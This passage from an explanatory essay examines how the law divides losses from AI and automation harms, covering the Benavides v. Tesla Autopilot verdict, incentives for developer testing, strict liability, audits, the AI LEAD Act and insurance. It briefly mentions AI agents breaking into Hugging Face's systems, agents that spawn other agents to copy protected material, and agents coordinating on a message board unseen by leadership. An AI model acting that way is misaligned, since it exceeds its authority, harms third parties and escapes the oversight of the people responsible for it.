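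The patient may also sue the clinic for negligence under Portuguese law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover such claims but, as Tran notes, never adopted it. The clinic's records could be important evidence in a negligence claim. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But Article 26 requires the clinic to keep the assistant's logs for only six months, unless the assistant's purpose or another law calls for longer, so the record of what it told her may no longer exist if she waits two years.

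## Dividing the loss: the Tesla verdict and the proposed rules

The patient in Lisbon could claim her whole loss from any liable company. American courts often divide a loss according to fault instead. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to decide each party's percentage of fault after a driver used Tesla's Autopilot on a road it was not designed for and hit two bystanders.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

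The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Off the highway, it limited the car to 45 miles per hour. McGee overrode the limit with the accelerator and reached 62 while Autopilot kept steering. He then dropped his phone, reached down for it and ran a stop sign. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

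About a minute earlier, the car had displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while the driver overrode it. The car later detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but did not warn him about them or brake.

Tesla knew that Autopilot had limits on such roads. The owner's manual said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* traces this complaint to a fatal crash in 2016. Tesla's records also showed that McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. After a strikeout he would often pull over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot.

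Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had admitted as much to the police, and both sides agreed that he could have avoided or lessened the crash by doing his job as a driver. But in June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). He knew that the car would not stop for a stop sign, but he thought it would stop for a parked car.

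Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to prove. Their own experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Drivers without Autopilot also run the same stop sign. The plaintiffs therefore had to persuade the jury that Autopilot had made McGee complacent.

### What the jury awarded

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), the jury valued the loss at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, a total of $129 million. Tesla's 33% share is about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

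Tesla does not owe the other $86 million, which is McGee's share. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and they bear whatever part of his share the settlement did not cover. If the plaintiffs could have claimed the full amount from either party, as under the European directive, Tesla would have carried the risk that McGee could not pay.

The result also depended on who was hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. The same defect can cost a manufacturer $243 million or nothing, depending on whether the crash injures a bystander or the driver. A company that expects mostly drivers to be hurt has much less reason to fix the defect.

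To award punitive damages, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence, meaning a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The law firm Hanson Bridgett finds it hard to call the award unreasonable for a company worth about $1 trillion. (The award is 0.02% of that value, not 0.0002% as the firm calculates.) But how much deterrence a company needs depends little on its wealth and more on the harm it causes and how often it escapes paying.

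### The appeal

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and in November was still asking it to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

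Business groups make the fullest argument for Tesla on foreseeable misuse in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs had said that the car should have blocked Autopilot outside suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The brief answers that none of these features was customary in 2019, and that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge of its time. It adds that the extra braking could have made cars stop for phantom obstacles and get hit from behind. It also argues that making Tesla pay because it had offered some safety technology but not more would act as a tax on innovation.

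These points are weaker for the road restriction than for the other two features. Autopilot already applied a lower speed limit off the highway, so the software could tell, at least roughly, what kind of road it was on. Tesla had also specified the restriction in its own manual. The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

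The punitive damages may be more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that punitive damages have no legal basis when the driver was primarily responsible. That doesn't quite follow, because a company can cause a third of a harm and still have consciously disregarded the danger. According to Electrek, a group of states argues that the trial court should have applied Florida's cap of three times compensatory damages. A cap based on Tesla's own share of those damages would be about $128 million and would reduce the punitive award by $72 million, but a cap based on the full $129 million would be $387 million and would leave the award unchanged.

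### Whether the recall fixed the misuse

In December 2023, more than four years after the crash, Tesla recalled about two million cars to address this kind of misuse. New software made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function off the highway, and suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Someone with McGee's 23 strikeouts would probably have lost access. But the software still let drivers use the function on roads outside the manual's limits.

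In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had linked at least 13 fatal crashes that happened before the fix to foreseeable misuse. It also had reports of 20 crashes involving cars with the new software, and its own early tests had raised concerns.

Twenty crashes among two million cars are not enough to show that the fix failed. NHTSA would need to compare the number of crashes per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update. Its objection to the design is easier to assess. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it, so that part relied on the same drivers whose inattention it was meant to correct.

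### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

A jury decides who was at fault in one past accident, while economists who study liability ask which rule would minimize the total cost of future accidents and precautions. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), added that a rule affects how much people do as well as how carefully they do it. A company that is liable only for carelessness pays nothing for the harm that remains after reasonable care, so it has no reason to sell less of a risky product. Under strict liability, it has to pay for that harm too. But if victims can also take precautions, full compensation may weaken their reason to do so.

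In the last few seconds on Card Sound Road, McGee could easily have prevented the crash by looking up. Over the life of the product, Tesla could change the software in every car at once, whereas relying on drivers means relying on millions of people never to reach for a phone. Who is better placed to prevent a crash therefore depends on the point in time considered, and a rule meant to influence design has to consider the earlier period, when the company can still change the software.

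The information is also scattered for AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which no company sees the whole system. The table combines this account with the abilities that the earlier cases revealed.

| Party | What it usually knows best | What it can prevent most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's limitations and the failures its tests have found | Failures that recur in every product built on the model |
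| Deployer | Its customers, tools and setting | Use in untested settings, and access to tools the task does not need |
| User | The purpose of a request, and their own circumstances | Deliberate misuse, and errors that they can recognise |

The table has no row for outsiders because they can do very little to prevent harm. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest when an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, since full compensation can hardly make the stranger careless.

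Disclosing a known failure can change who the cheapest avoider is. A clinic that knows its triage assistant fails in Portuguese can avoid the harm by not using it in Portuguese. If the developer keeps the failure to itself, only the developer can act on it. Reed and colleagues observe that companies often withhold such knowledge for commercial reasons. They would divide responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but the regulated business that uses the AI would keep the main responsibility. Microsoft, which sells AI to such businesses, funded the research.

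Users are a less dependable safeguard when the AI is an agent. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring may not work when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it acts at superhuman speed. Asking a user to approve a purchase can be an easy safeguard, but a user cannot read 10,000 actions an hour.

### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and may revise their own. After three rounds in late 2025, the panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable.

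Saeri and colleagues conclude that the people best placed to act are not those who suffer most if nobody does. Liability is supposed to close that gap, but the study does not show what rule would do so. Its definition of responsibility combines three things that can belong to different parties: the ability to address a risk, the obligation to do so, and causal influence over the harm. For instance, a regulator may have a duty to act against fraud by chatbot without being the right party to compensate the victim.

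The experts also did not estimate what each party's precautions would cost or how developers would react to liability. If strict liability led a developer to withdraw a useful product, or a lenient rule led it to stop testing, that rule could be a poor one even if every expert agreed that developers were responsible.

### When it pays not to look

Suppose a developer has finished its usual tests and is considering a further search that would cost $200,000. There is a 30% chance that the search would find a harmful region in the model. The region would cause $2 million of harm if left alone, and fixing it would cost $100,000.

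Searching costs $230,000 on average, because the developer always pays for the search and has a 30% chance of also paying for the fix. Not searching causes $600,000 of harm on average. Searching therefore saves everyone taken together an average of $370,000. Whether the developer searches depends on how much of that harm it would have to pay for.

| What the developer must pay for | Average cost without the search | Average cost with it | Does it search? |
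|---|---|---|---|
| Failures it knew about | $0 | $230,000 | No |
| All harm | $600,000 | $230,000 | Yes |
| 33% of all harm, Tesla's share | $198,000 | $230,000 | No |
| Failures it should have known about, proved in half of cases | $300,000 | $230,000 | Yes |
| Failures it should have known about, proved in a quarter of cases | $150,000 | $230,000 | No |

If a developer is liable only for failures it knows about, it has an incentive not to look for others, because it saves the cost of searching and avoids liability for what it would have found. Making it liable for all harm removes that incentive, because it pays the same for a given harm whether or not it looked.

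A "should have known" rule falls between the two, depending on what injured people can prove. The developer searches only if they can show, in more than about 38% of cases (230,000 / 600,000 = 0.383), that a reasonable search would have found the region. In a 1992 article on liability and information about risk, Shavell made the general point that under a negligence rule, a company's incentive to learn about a danger depends on how courts treat a company that did not learn about it.

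The third row shows how dividing fault can weaken deterrence. A developer that expects to pay a third of the harm will skip a search whose benefit to society is nearly three times its cost. Punitive damages can restore the incentive. In *Benavides*, they brought the amount Tesla owed to 1.9 times the whole loss. At that ratio, skipping the search would cost the developer in the example over $1.1 million.

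Strict liability has a similar weakness when victims do not sue. If only a third of the harm leads to a successful claim, not searching costs the developer $200,000, and it again does nothing. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for this, so that a company held liable for one harm in three would pay three times the harm in that case.

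Strict liability would not make developers search endlessly either. With a 5% chance of finding the region, the search and any fix would cost $205,000 on average to prevent $100,000 of expected harm. The developer would sensibly skip the search and pay for any harm that occurred. Under a negligence rule or the European development-risk defence, the injured person would probably bear that loss.

### Strict liability and near misses

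Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed strict liability for harm from advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His main concern is harm too large for anyone to pay for. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, whether its model causes $10 billion or $1 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger harm than the smaller one.

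Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a certain kind of agent break-in usually does $1 million of damage, but one in 1,000 would cause a $50 billion disaster, too large for anyone to compensate. That risk adds $50 million to the expected harm of each break-in, so a developer responsible for an ordinary one would owe $51 million.

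The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of case he has in mind, since 700 agents with other targets might have done far more damage. But a court would have to estimate how much more, and how likely it was. In this example, a tenfold error in the odds would change the damages by $45 million or more. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare model behaviour were often off by that much, even though they dealt with questions that researchers could put to the model.

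American constitutional law is another obstacle to Weil's scheme. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be valid, and the award in the example is 50 times the compensation. The scheme would probably need legislation, or at least a new justification that the courts accept.

Critics of strict liability add that developers do not capture all the benefits of their products. A company that pays for every injury its medical chatbot causes, but earns nothing extra for each illness it catches early, may withdraw a product that does more good than harm. However, plaintiffs' lawyers discussing the Tesla award told the Eleventh Circuit that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products, according to *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026). Both effects can occur at once, because liability makes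 improving a product more profitable but also reduces the profit from selling it. Which effect is larger probably differs between a companion app and a diagnostic tool.

### Fault, foresight and the developer's own tests

Another approach keeps fault as the basis of liability but makes it easier to prove. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts with a case where intent is hard to prove. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that reproduce protected material on a large scale. The agents cannot be sued because the law does not treat them as persons. The user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool.

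Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts judge the people behind an AI system by examining how it operated. Courts would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then use a diagram of causes to help divide blame among the developer, any company that retrained the model, the deployer and the user. The obvious objection is that a system's ability to predict a harm does not show that its developer predicted it.

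A developer's own test records are better evidence of what it could foresee. A court could go further and treat the company as knowing everything in them, even if the managers who approved the release had not read them. That would have mattered at OpenAI, where one team knew about the agents' message board but the leaders handling the outage did not.

Used alone, this rule recreates the first row of the table, because a court cannot impute knowledge to a company with no test records. The families in *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases joined with it face the same difficulty. Barring plaintiffs from using test records would remove the penalty for testing, but it would also deprive injured people of what may be their best evidence. It would be better to also count missing tests against the developer. The court would then compare the developer's records with the searches that a careful company would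 have run.

### Protection for audited developers

Some proposals reward testing directly. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. An early version offered developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the model. Supporters hoped that expert auditors could update their standards faster than a legislature and that developers would agree to be audited in return for more certainty.

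How well this works depends on what the auditor requires. In the invented example, a developer whose certificate blocks every claim would owe no damages if it skipped the $200,000 search, so it will run the search only if the auditor insists. An audit that tested only English conversations would still protect the developer from claims about Portuguese ones. The injured person would then bear a risk that neither the developer nor the auditor had examined.

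Auditors may also compete for clients by demanding less of them. Even a conscientious auditor can miss the same problems as the companies it checks, as Irregular's faulty test environments showed. Weaker protection would reduce both dangers. The certificate could create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could rebut it by showing that the audit had left out an obvious use.

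*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies a related bargain, in which an online platform must admit a user's AI agent only if the agent meets a verifiable safety standard. The model concerns access to accounts, not compensation, but the underlying problem is similar. A company that makes agents gains only part of the benefit when it reduces risks to other people, so it invests too little in safety if access is unconditional. Making access conditional on safety can correct this if the certifier can measure the risk well enough, which is difficult for harmful behaviour in untested regions.

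### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. It would let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers under federal law for defective design, inadequate warnings and similar failures. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

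This comes close to the least-cost rule, because whoever made the relevant change would be liable. The hard cases arise when a deployer puts an unmodified model in an untested setting, such as the homework app for teenagers. The app's owner might know much more about its users than the developer does. But treating every new setting as misuse would let developers avoid liability by listing very few approved uses, much as Tesla's manual did.

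A federal law would give developers a single standard only to the extent that it displaced state law. Plaintiffs would still have to prove the defect.

### Indemnities and insurance

Companies can also divide the loss by contract. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's legal costs and damages. Since 2023, Microsoft and other developers have offered business customers indemnities against some copyright claims. These promises concern intellectual property, so they would not help a clinic whose chatbot had injured a patient. A deployer can also indemnify the developer against claims about its product.

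In principle, two well-informed companies would assign the risk to whichever could reduce it more cheaply and adjust the price to match. But the developer knows more about the model and often writes the contract, so a small deployer may accept a risk that it can neither measure nor reduce. An indemnity also has no value if the company that gave it runs out of money.

Insurance can help with that last problem, and it can encourage testing if the insurer takes testing into account. In the invented example under strict liability, an insurer would have to charge at least $600,000 to cover a developer that had not searched, but very little to cover one that had searched and fixed what it found. The difference in premiums would pay for the search. If the insurer could not tell the two apart, it would have to charge both the same, and the insured developer would have no reason to search.

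Insurers have reason to be wary of AI because many customers may rely on the same model. Suppose that 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totalling $10 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If all the deployers use one model and its failure hits them together, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces a $1 billion bill about once a century and no claims in other years.

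Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. A deployer whose ordinary business insurance contains such an exclusion may discover only after an accident that it is not covered.

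Exclusions could create a market for separate AI policies, in which insurers ask for test results and base their prices on them. Lawmakers could speed this up by requiring developers to carry insurance, as Weil suggests. They would have to require cover that insurers can provide, because no insurer can cover a loss larger than its reserves, and requiring a policy that nobody sells would amount to a ban. If a small deployer without insurance loses a lawsuit, it can pay only until its money runs out, and the injured person bears the rest of the loss.
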